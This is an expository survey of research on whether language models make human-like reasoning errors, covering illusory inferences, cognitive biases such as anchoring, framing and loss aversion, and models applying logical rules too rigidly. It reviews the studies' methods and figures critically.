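If one procedure produces both modus ponens and the card error, a system that learns the procedure might make the error even if its training text contains no examples of it. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that a model trained to imitate human common sense should commit the familiar fallacies even if the great majority of its training text reasons correctly. There is less reason to expect this if each error comes from its own shortcut. If they are right, developers couldn't get rid of the errors by removing bad arguments from the training text.

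The argument is plausible, but good human writing includes people pointing out that something doesn't follow, as well as modus ponens. A model that learns from those objections has evidence against dropping alternatives too early. A direct test would train a model on valid arguments alone and then give it the card problem. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica instead tested commercial models, whose training text presumably contained fallacies that the models could have copied.

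They used 61 problems compiled from the main examples in Koralus's book on the theory, including card problems, Wason's task, and questions about probability and choice. Many were variants of problems that people had got wrong in experiments, while for others the human answer was only the theory's prediction. In March 2023 the researchers gave the problems to three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long out of date. The table below shows how the models answered when asked what, if anything, followed. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures by subtraction and division.

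| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Wrong, as the theory predicts | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Wrong in some other way | 26% | 19% | 2% |
| Predicted errors as a share of all errors | 41% | 63% | 94% |

The predicted fallacies became more frequent between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 their number hardly changed, but their share of all errors rose because other errors almost disappeared. The increase also depended on the form of the question. GPT-4 was more likely to produce a fallacy itself than to accept one it was shown. When the researchers supplied the predicted conclusion and asked whether it followed, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 endorsed a fallacy in 18%, 23% and 20% of cases, with no significant change, while correct answers rose from 48% to 72%.

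Koralus and Wang-Maścianica then tried to prevent the errors. They took the problems on which each model had made the most basic kind of predicted error and added one of two instructions. The first was to reason step by step. The second was to list the premises, turn each into a question, treat the questions as possible alternatives, and then reason step by step. The second worked much better for GPT-3.5, preventing 14 of 17 errors, while the first prevented 4. The two did about equally well for GPT-3, where each prevented 4 of 8 errors, and for GPT-4, where the first prevented 8 of 19 and the second 7. Some of these errors might have gone away if the researchers had asked again without either instruction.

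*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) also uses questions in this way, though not to prevent fallacies. It had Alibaba's Qwen3 models work through steps based on the erotetic theory, such as checking what a question presupposes or reopening it. With large enough models, the system matched or beat their built-in reasoning mode on tasks including arithmetic and programming, but not on tasks involving risk and uncertainty. It also used steps modelled on brain networks, so the results don't show how much the questions contributed.

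### A test on 38 models

Sixty-one problems from a book is a small set, and the famous ones may have been in the models' training data. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, including Koralus, therefore generated new problems by computer for *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (2025). They published it at a machine-learning conference in 2026 under a more cautious title, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*.

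Their program, PyETR, calculates what the erotetic theory predicts a person would conclude from a set of premises. The researchers started with a small bank of standard arguments, including modus ponens and the card error. The program picked premises from the bank at random and altered them, for instance by negating a statement or adding an alternative. It kept adding premises until the problem contained 4 to 11 basic statements and the predicted conclusion was a single definite claim that didn't follow from the premises. This produced 383 problems.

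The researchers then worded the problems using twelve themes, mostly invented ones, so that beliefs about the world would not affect the answers. In the alchemy theme, for example, cosmic dust might be transmuting or immortality-granting. Each problem ended with a question about what, if anything, followed, and a note that the answer might be nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini translated the replies into logical notation without seeing the premises, and software checked whether each conclusion followed and whether the theory predicted it.

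One problem had two premises: moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, and either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This doesn't follow, because the first premise is true whether or not moon 2 is visible, and asteroid B might be the visible one.

For each model, the researchers calculated

fallacy rate = (wrong answers that the theory predicts) ÷ (all wrong answers).

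This is error composition, with the theory's predictions in place of the answers people typically give. The 38 models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5. The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

Models with higher ratings tended to have higher fallacy rates. The rank correlation was *ρ* = 0.360, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If there were no relation, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 2.7% of the time (*p* = 0.0265). Ratings had no detectable relation to correctness (*r* = 0.004). The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%.

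The evidence for the correlation is weaker than the *p*-value suggests, because the calculation treats the 38 models as independent. Many are closely related, including two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of Claude 2. The correlation could also partly reflect human voters favouring models that reason as they do, but the fallacy rate rose with the estimated amount of computation used in training as well (*ρ* = 0.489), and that measure doesn't depend on votes.

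The lack of a link with correctness is harder to interpret, because the software accepted any conclusion that followed from the premises, however trivial. A model would be marked correct for repeating a premise or for replying that nothing follows. A weak model that gave such answers could outscore a strong one that attempted more substantial conclusions, so the scores partly reflect how cautious a model's answers are.

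### A larger share of fewer errors

The preprint stated that more capable models become more likely to commit human-like errors. The correlation doesn't show this, since the fallacy rate leaves out all the correct answers. The chance that an answer is a human-like error is

(share of answers that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers that are human-like).

Suppose an older model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and 15 of those errors are typical human ones. A newer model gets 20 wrong, 10 of them typical human errors. The human-like share of errors has doubled from 25% to 50%, but the number of human-like errors has fallen by a third. Richardson and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between capability and fallacies as a proportion of all answers. A real increase in that proportion is still possible, but their results don't establish one.

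Something very close to the invented example happened on the abstract puzzles in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, which require working out a rule from a few worked examples and applying it to a new grid of coloured cells. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with low, medium and high reasoning effort, then searched for short computer programs that reproduced its wrong answers. Some of these programs fitted at least one of the worked examples but not all, as if the model had settled on a rule too soon. People often make this kind of error too. The last column is the product of the two before it.

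| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced | Share with a partly fitting rule | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 1,565 | 14.7% | 230 |
| Medium | 51% | 1,031 | 19.6% | 202 |
| High | 72% | 355 | 33.0% | 117 |

With more reasoning, the number of these errors fell by about half, but their share more than doubled. Among the human errors that the programs reproduced on the same set of puzzles, the share was 22%, so at high effort the model's share had moved past the human one rather than closer to it. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The puzzles require finding a rule rather than drawing a conclusion, and the comparison is between settings of a single model. Still, the comparison suggests that the share might rise in general because haphazard errors disappear first as a model improves.

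### Reversing the premises for models

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica noticed that GPT-4 drew an illusory conclusion from one card problem, but not when the premises were reversed. Richardson and colleagues tested this systematically by reversing the order of the premises in problems on which a model had committed a predicted fallacy. Depending on the model, this replaced between 20% and 88% of the fallacies with correct answers. They found the effect statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

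These figures aren't directly comparable with the ten-point drop in people, though they look much larger. Mascarenhas and Koralus compared the error rates of two whole groups, while Richardson and colleagues counted how many of a model's original errors disappeared after the reversal. Some of those errors would probably have disappeared if the researchers had repeated the question unchanged, and the percentages don't include any new errors that the reversal caused on other problems.

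In the published example, Google's Gemma 2 9B made an error in a problem about psychic powers, then avoided it when the premises came in reverse order. But the second version was about engineered organisms, so the subject had changed as well. The example is also a poor illustration of the order effect because the theory that is supposed to explain the effect predicts the same fallacy in both orders for this problem. The models may well be sensitive to order as people are, but a fair test would repeat every problem in both orders, with the same wording, and compare the totals.

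### Whose errors, and after how much thought?

The program kept only problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. That is a sensible way to collect many errors for study, but the results can't show how often models commit such fallacies in ordinary use. The 383 problems also weren't tested on people. The theory has predicted people's answers well on short problems like the one about the ace and the queen, but some of the generated problems are much longer, and people may lose track or give up.

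A model can also give the answer the theory predicts without following the theory's steps. Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini concluded, as predicted, that an invented element called darkonium is not radioactive. When explaining its answer afterwards, it claimed that because another element, voidite, is self-repairing, voidite must not be self-repairing. Dropping an alternative too early would not produce that contradiction.

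The models had little opportunity to think, because the prompts told them to answer immediately and reasoning models could use at most 2,400 tokens (pieces of text, typically a word or part of one) for their reasoning. By comparison, GPT-OSS-120B could use up to 65,536 tokens on the grid puzzles for its reasoning and answer together. Writing out steps nearly removed the effect of believability on syllogisms in two Qwen models, and it may do the same for illusory inferences. The reversal results provide slight evidence for this, since the percentage and test statistic for OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, imply that it had committed only two of the predicted fallacies in the first place.

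All 38 models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on a different task, conditional sentences in four languages, and found that some followed formal logic perfectly where people read more into the sentences.

To be useful for predicting people's fallacies, a model must commit them about as often as people do. By the same calculation as for o1-mini, GPT-4.5 committed a predicted fallacy on about 25 of the 383 problems, or 7%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 110, or 29%. Around 90% of people draw the illusory conclusion in the simple card problems. The human rate on the generated problems could be much lower, but until someone measures it, nobody can tell which of the two models would predict people better.

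## Biases in judgement and choice, and how far newer models still show them

Solving the puzzles about violinists and playing cards means working out what follows from some premises. More often, people have to judge how large or likely something is, or choose between options, and they make typical errors in these tasks too. Four well-known biases of this kind are anchoring, framing, the conjunction fallacy and loss aversion.

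Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgements. Shops exploit it by showing old prices, but it also affects estimates of fact. *The Bias is in the Details* describes someone who reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, then guesses that a few hundred thousand people live in the state. The true figure is over 20 million. Framing is the effect of wording on a choice between the same options. In another of the paper's examples, a patient prefers a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% mortality rate, although 11% mortality means that 89% survive.

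The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second, because it sounds more like her. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

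P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, if a teller) ≤ P(teller).

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. For example, many people would turn down a coin toss that wins them $110 on heads and costs them $100 on tails.

Anchoring and the conjunction fallacy distort beliefs, which can be checked against the facts or probability theory. Loss aversion and many framing effects concern preferences, where it is less obvious what counts as a mistake. Economists usually judge choices by expected utility theory, which weights the value a person places on each possible outcome by its probability. Under this theory, people can be cautious, but they shouldn't change their minds just because the same outcomes are described differently.

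### Errors that grew and then disappeared

An early study, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), suggested that such errors might be temporary. It tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on trick questions. One type describes something that doubles in size every day and fills a space in 60 days, and asks when the space was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting. The researchers wrote 150 new maths problems with similar traps so that models could not simply repeat published solutions.

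The smallest models seldom gave the tempting wrong answer, because they seldom understood the question. That answer became common in the larger versions of GPT-3, then rare in ChatGPT. The last column breaks down the errors and counts the tempting ones as human-like.

| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error | Error composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
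| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

On illusory inferences, the share of errors that were human-like tended to rise as models improved. On judgement and choice tasks, this share rose and then fell sharply along with the number of errors, so it does not always rise as models improve.

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but that explains only part of their improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues required the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-4 also did better than the GPT-3 model on questions with a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses (rather than Noah) took on the Ark. The GPT-3 model accepted the false assumption in 72% of these questions, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

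*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports the same three stages in experiments with reworded versions of the Linda problem and similar trick arithmetic problems. Older OpenAI models gave senseless answers, intermediate ones made human-like errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. But the questions that people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models. When the researchers retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, their performance had changed, sometimes for the worse.

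These studies did not test anchoring, framing or loss aversion. A model that has become good at sums may still let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, or treat a loss differently from a missed gain.

### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, examined beliefs and preferences separately. They took ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences from psychology and economics, and put each question to twelve models 100 times. They chose three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta: a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. They classed an answer as rational if it fitted probability theory or expected utility theory, and as human-like if it was irrational in the way most people's answers are.

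One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the certain option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble gives you an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B consistently took the certain option in both.

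The table shows the results for the four large models. The first two columns count only questions on which one kind of answer had a clear majority. The last two columns give the share of human-like answers to the anchoring and loss aversion questions.

| | Belief questions, mostly rational (of 10) | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) | Anchoring | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
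| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 | 57% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 0% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 | 100% | 0% |

None of the four newer models committed the conjunction fallacy in any run. Compared with older models from the same companies, they were 41 percentage points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. On preference questions, they were 23 points less likely to answer rationally and 27 points more likely to give human-like answers. Larger models showed the same pattern when compared with smaller ones of their generation, although the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant.

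This striking result is based on six preference questions, and asking the same question 100 times doesn't show how a model would answer a different one. Many of the questions are also well known, so their answers may have been in the training data.

A forecasting experiment avoided that problem by using newly generated numbers. Each series followed the rule

*x*ₜ = *μ* + *ρx*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ,

where *μ* is a constant, *ε*ₜ is a random shock and *ρ* is the share of the last value that carries over to the next. If *ρ* is 0, an unusually high value says nothing about what comes next. People tend to forecast as if *ρ* were higher than it is, so they expect the high value to last. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the team used as the smaller models, did this too. The large models' forecasts of the next value implied roughly the right *ρ*, but when Bini and colleagues asked for a forecast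 five steps ahead, the large models made the human error as well.

The "advanced" models in this study date from 2023 and 2024. *The Bias is in the Details* included newer ones, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1. With help from psychologists, its researchers wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, filled in the specifics of each in 25 ways, and wrote each version at five levels of detail. Software then judged which option each reply favoured. Across 45 models and 2.8 million replies, the average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Alibaba's tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B.

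The best models had improved more on framing than on anchoring. On framing, o4-mini chose the biased option only 6% of the time, while the worst model chose it 87% of the time. The lowest rate on anchoring was 19%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Preferences did not become steadily more human-like in newer models. Between Gemini 1.5 Flash and its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate of biased answers fell from 62% to 26% on questions about gains and losses, and from 68% to 32% on framing.

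The study had no human participants, so these percentages can't show whether a model is more or less biased than people. A model that picked options at random would also pick the biased one fairly often, so confusion may explain much of the smallest models' scores. One of the paper's examples of a bias about losses is a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but someone might turn it down out of ordinary caution, without giving losses extra weight.

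### Where models behave unlike people

A model can also fail to show a bias that is common in people. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems where two independent causes can produce the same effect. For instance, a car may fail to start because the battery is flat or because the tank is empty. If the car doesn't start and you learn that the tank is empty, you have less reason to suspect the battery. Psychologists call this explaining away, and one can measure it as

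EA = P(flat battery, given no start and a full tank) − P(flat battery, given no start and an empty tank).

If these probabilities are 90% and 40%, EA is 0.5. People usually explain away too little. The students averaged about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. People also tend to let one cause affect their estimate of the other before they know anything about the effect, as if an empty tank by itself made a flat battery more likely. Most models treated the causes as independent, as the instructions specified.

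Despite these differences, the models ranked the situations by probability in much the same order as the students, with correlations of up to about 0.85. A high correlation with human judgements therefore doesn't guarantee that a model shares human biases.

To find out why people and models differed, Dettki and colleagues fitted their answers to the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^*C*₁ (1 − *m*₂)^*C*₂.

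Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the causes, and *b* is the chance that the effect occurs without either. Compared with the students' answers, most models' answers implied stronger causes and less influence from anything unmentioned. The problems gave no figures for these quantities, so there was no single correct answer. The students may have been sensibly allowing for unmentioned causes, such as a neglectful owner who lets the tank run dry and doesn't look after the battery either.

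Models can also make good decisions in ways that people don't. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. In one task, players repeatedly draw cards from four decks without knowing what the decks pay. Two decks offer large immediate rewards but do worse in the long run. All five models learned to avoid these decks better than people did. The researchers also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices, and estimated that every language model except GPT-4o was more loss-averse than people were.

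In another task, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet on the colour. People staked about a quarter of their points when the split was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever the split, and they earned the highest scores. If a bet wins or loses the stake, betting as much as possible earns the most on average even at six to four, so people earned fewer points by being cautious. But anyone who used these two models to predict human bets would greatly overestimate them when the split was close.

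Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' choices were consistent, for example whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Models were more consistent when they reasoned before answering. The researchers then studied the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B in more detail. To measure loss aversion, they offered it gambles with an even chance of winning an amount *G* or losing an amount *L*, and found the line

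*G* = *λL*

along which it was equally likely to accept or refuse. Someone with a *λ* of 2 would risk losing $10 only for the chance to win at least $20. Qwen3-4B showed little sign of loss aversion, and when choosing between a certain gain and a gamble it nearly always took whichever paid more on average.

People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, which psychologists call the endowment effect, but Qwen3-4B's selling prices were lower than its buying prices. It also strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds. People share this preference, called ambiguity aversion, and all four large models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* showed it in every run. So reasoning did not remove every human-like preference, although Tak and colleagues found that it moved models towards maximising the average payoff.

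### Signed scores and longer reasoning

A model that moves in the opposite direction from people is also departing from the norm, but its bias isn't human-like. Whether a study notices this depends on how it scores the answers. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 management scenarios from an existing test set, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version meant to trigger the bias. The models answered each version ten times by choosing from a numbered scale, and the score was

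*s* = *k*(*μ*ₜ − *μ*꜀) / (*n* − 1),

where *μ*ₜ is the average answer to the triggering version, *μ*꜀ is the average answer to the neutral version and *n* is the number of options. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that *s* is positive when the model moves in the direction that people do.

Suppose a scenario asks what share of customers will renew a contract, on a scale with 11 options. In the neutral version, two models choose option 5 on average. The triggering version mentions an irrelevant high number, which would draw people upwards. The first model moves to 7 and the second to 3, so their scores are

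(7 − 5)/10 = +0.2 and (3 − 5)/10 = −0.2.

These signed scores average 0, as if the number had no effect. Unsigned scores ignore direction, so both models score 0.2. This shows that the number affected both models, but not that only one of them moved in the same direction as people do. A study of human-like bias needs the signed score, while someone who wants answers that ignore irrelevant details should also look at the unsigned one.

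Another weakness of unsigned scores is that chance variation can only raise them. If a model's answers typically vary by about two options on the 11-option scale from run to run, ten runs of each version would give an average unsigned score of about 0.07 even with no bias. Kraishan found average unsigned scores of roughly 0.25 to 0.30, so most of the effect was probably real, but small differences between models mean little.

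Averaged over seven models, only anchoring had a positive signed score. In the table, confirmation bias means favouring what supports an existing belief, and escalation of commitment means sticking with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it. The last column shows whether each result was statistically reliable across the five scenarios.

| Bias | Average signed score | Reliable? |
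|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Yes |
| Availability | −0.035 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | No |
| Framing | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | No |

On an 11-option scale, the anchoring score corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 options. All seven models leaned the same way as humans on anchoring, and the opposite way on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment. Kraishan argues from this agreement that the choice of scenarios alone doesn't explain the reversals. But every model answered the same scenarios, so the way they were written could have pushed all seven in the same direction.

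The study mainly tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Kraishan compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 with an ordinary one. The reasoning models' unsigned bias scores were 0.031 higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four families, and bias did not reliably fall as models reasoned for longer.

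However, the models didn't reason for very long. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used at most 620 on average and GPT-5.1 about 117, whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and used between about 1,300 and 1,600 on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what several thousand tokens of reasoning would do.

Another problem with the unsigned score for loss aversion is that it counts any difference between the two versions of a scenario as a bias, on the assumption that they differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised expected value would produce the negative scores on these choices. If so, a model that maximised expected value perfectly would get a high bias score. Reasoning moved the models in *Sparks of Rationality* towards expected value, and a similar shift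 here could make reasoning models look more biased.

*The Bias is in the Details* reports somewhat better results for reasoning models. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B chose the biased option 20% of the time on average, against 31% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, and it did better on all eight biases. But a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Meta's Llama did no better than Llama 3.3 70B, with both at 26%.

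Reasoning may help most when a model can work out the right answer. It can calculate when a doubling quantity fills half a space, or notice that 11% mortality means 89% survival. When a question asks for an estimate and includes an irrelevant number, there may be no calculation that would show how far the number has shifted the answer. This would explain why anchoring persists after models stop failing trick arithmetic questions, though none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

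### Why the results conflict

Findings on loss aversion vary widely, partly because the studies measured different things. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were mostly loss-averse on one question, and four of the five models in the card task seemed more loss-averse than people. Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion, and Kraishan's seven models tended toward the opposite. Refusing to toss a coin for money is a single decision, whereas the figure from the card task comes from a mathematical model of how players learn from wins and losses. A language model might learn quickly from penalties and still accept any bet that makes money on average.

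Familiar questions are another source of disagreement. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the classic errors, but gives no figures for this. Its main experiments covered eight model families, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without reasoning. The models answered 96% of standard probability exercises correctly, but only 59% of a set designed to mislead intuition. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the misleading set, at 84%. On famous paradoxes in their usual form, nearly all answers were right, except on Simpson's paradox. When the researchers changed the story but kept the mathematics the same, performance fell by more than 20%.

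One of their problems shows how knowing a famous puzzle can mislead a model. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car rather than a sheep. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the altered version, the contestant wants the golden sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep and reveals the ordinary sheep.

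In this version, the contestant should stay. The ordinary sheep is now in view, so the chosen door hides either the golden sheep or the car. If it hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had only an even chance of doing so. The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind the chosen door. Several models nevertheless recommended switching, which is the right answer to the original puzzle. People who get the original wrong usually think that switching makes no difference, so the models' mistake isn't the typical human one and looks more like a memorised answer to the original.

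So success on famous questions is weak evidence that a bias is gone. But the low scores on the misleading set don't prove that human-like biases remain, because the study only marked answers as right or wrong and didn't count how many errors were the ones people typically make.

Whether an answer counts as correct can depend on the norm used to judge it. Declining the coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 goes against expected value, but expected utility theory permits it for someone to whom $100 matters a lot. The students in Dettki and colleagues' study look biased if the two stated causes are the only ones, and less biased if there may be others. Logic and probability theory are enough to settle the Linda problem, but not to determine how much risk someone ought to take.

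Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect how much bias a model shows. In *The Bias is in the Details*, more detailed instructions reduced the share of answers showing availability bias from 28% to 13%. But moving from the least detailed instructions to the middle level increased the share of answers that blamed someone's character when the situation might explain their behaviour, from 33% to 48%. Two studies using the same scenario could therefore reach different conclusions about a model because one gave it more detailed instructions.

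Studies can also disagree about how biased a model is just because some don't include a neutral version of each question. Suppose a model picks the cautious option 30% of the time, whether or not the question mentions a loss. A study that only counts cautious answers to questions about losses would report a bias of 30%, while one that compares them with answers to the neutral versions would report none.

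Finally, a finding about "language models" may depend on which ones the researchers tested. Even two sizes of the same model can behave differently. Qwen3-4B required a smaller reward for a longer wait, which makes little sense, while the larger Qwen3-8B required a bigger one, as people do. *Behavioral Economics of AI* would have found no loss aversion among its large models if it had tested only those from OpenAI and Meta.

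Anchoring is the strongest candidate for a human-like bias that newer models still have. All seven of Kraishan's models showed it, and every model in *The Bias is in the Details* showed at least some. But neither study tested people on its anchoring questions, so it is unclear whether the same numbers would shift people's estimates as much.

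## When a departure from formal logic is not an error

Departing from the rules of logic is not always a mistake. Suppose a father tells his daughter, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50." She doesn't mow it and expects no money. Her conclusion doesn't follow logically, because he hasn't said what he will do if she doesn't mow the lawn, but she has understood him correctly. Or suppose you hear that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and then find out that she isn't in Sweden. A standard rule of logic leads to the conclusion that she is in Stockholm, but anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will reject it.

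A test of logical form alone would mark these two responses wrong, along with the argument that tarantulas must be spiders because they have eight legs. Only the tarantula argument is bad reasoning. The daughter understood what her father meant, and the person who won't conclude that Anne is in Stockholm is using knowledge that the rule leaves out. Training all three habits out of a model would make it worse at understanding people.

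### Knowing where Stockholm is

The rule in the Anne example, disjunctive syllogism, goes from "A or B" and "not B" to "A". It works if Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany. In *RULEBREAKERS*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025) built 25,600 test items from such cases. Half are rulebreakers, in which a rule of logic yields a conclusion that, given common knowledge, contradicts the premises. Each rulebreaker has a partner that differs only in the name of a country or category, such as Germany instead of Sweden, and whose conclusion does not contradict the premises.

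Some items use a different rule, modus tollens. In one of these, the premises are that if Anne is in Sweden, she is not in Stockholm, and that Anne is in Stockholm. By modus tollens, it follows that she is not in Sweden. Others use categories instead of places, such as trumpets and brass instruments.

In each pair, a model should reject the rulebreaker's conclusion and accept the partner's. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which it does both. Random answers would score 25%, and a model that accepted everything would score 0%. The table shows the results for seven models, averaged over ten wordings of the question.

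| | Rulebreakers rejected | Partners accepted | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 86.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.7% | 100.0% | 49.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 91.0% | 47.6% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 38.2% | 89.6% | 29.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 21.1% | 99.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.1% | 100.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.1% | 100.0% | 7.1% |

The models mostly failed by applying the rules too rigidly. They knew which country each city was in, because the researchers had removed every city that any model failed to place. Familiarity still seemed to matter, since most models did somewhat better with cities they could place more confidently. People are also more likely to notice the contradiction when they know the places well. All seven models date from 2024 and had to answer in one word, so the results don't show how a reasoning model would do.

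The low scores are partly due to the choice of norm. Some wordings asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, or whether one could deduce it from them. The textbook answer is "yes", because the two statements about Anne can't both be true given that Stockholm is in Sweden, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Tests of belief bias reward the same kind of answer, such as accepting that penguins can fly if all birds can. A sensible person who hears the two statements about Anne doubts one of them. This is consistent with logic, which covers what follows from the premises but not whether to keep believing them.

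The charge of rigidity is stronger when the question asks for common sense. In one variation, Chan and colleagues presented the second premise as fact and asked whether the conclusion was correct "based on the provided context and commonsense knowledge". GPT-4o's paired accuracy rose only to 32%, and it still accepted about two-thirds of the rulebreakers. Llama 3 8B scored highest, at 69%. For human behaviour, the researchers relied on three earlier experiments, with 28, 80 and 41 participants, rather than testing people on their own items. Those participants generally avoided such conclusions when they recognised the contradiction.

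Chan and colleagues warn that using formal logic to improve models may push them further from human reasoning. They compared a Llama 3.1 8B model with a version fine-tuned on logic exercises. The fine-tuned version accepted slightly more of the good conclusions, but its paired accuracy was 19%, against 61% for the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 51% to 31% with a method that passes formulas to a logic program, and to 10% with one that has the model reason in symbols. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised its score to 65%.

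That evidence comes from only two models, both old, but the cause of the problem is clear. Once a program has turned the first statement into "A or B", the formula no longer records that Stockholm is in Sweden. The SemEval systems that judged syllogisms so well by reducing them to their form would lose such facts too. One remedy would be to add the missing fact as a premise, so that the logic program could report a contradiction.

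### What the speaker meant

The daughter's conclusion about the $50 involves pragmatic enrichment, which means reading more into a sentence than it literally says because one assumes the speaker is being cooperative. *Insights into pragmatic strengthening from a new training paradigm* (Bade, Chung and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Yolanda had spinach and eggs for lunch, and someone reports that she liked the spinach. A listener will infer that she didn't like the eggs, because a helpful speaker would otherwise have mentioned them. The same sentence would not suggest this if Yolanda had eaten only spinach.

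This explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. It also explains why people infer "not all" from "some". For example, "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed. According to van Tiel, in *Approaches to scalar inferences*, some linguists now think that a silent operator in the sentence's grammar adds the extra meaning, without any reasoning about the speaker. On either view, a listener who draws the conclusion is using the language normally.

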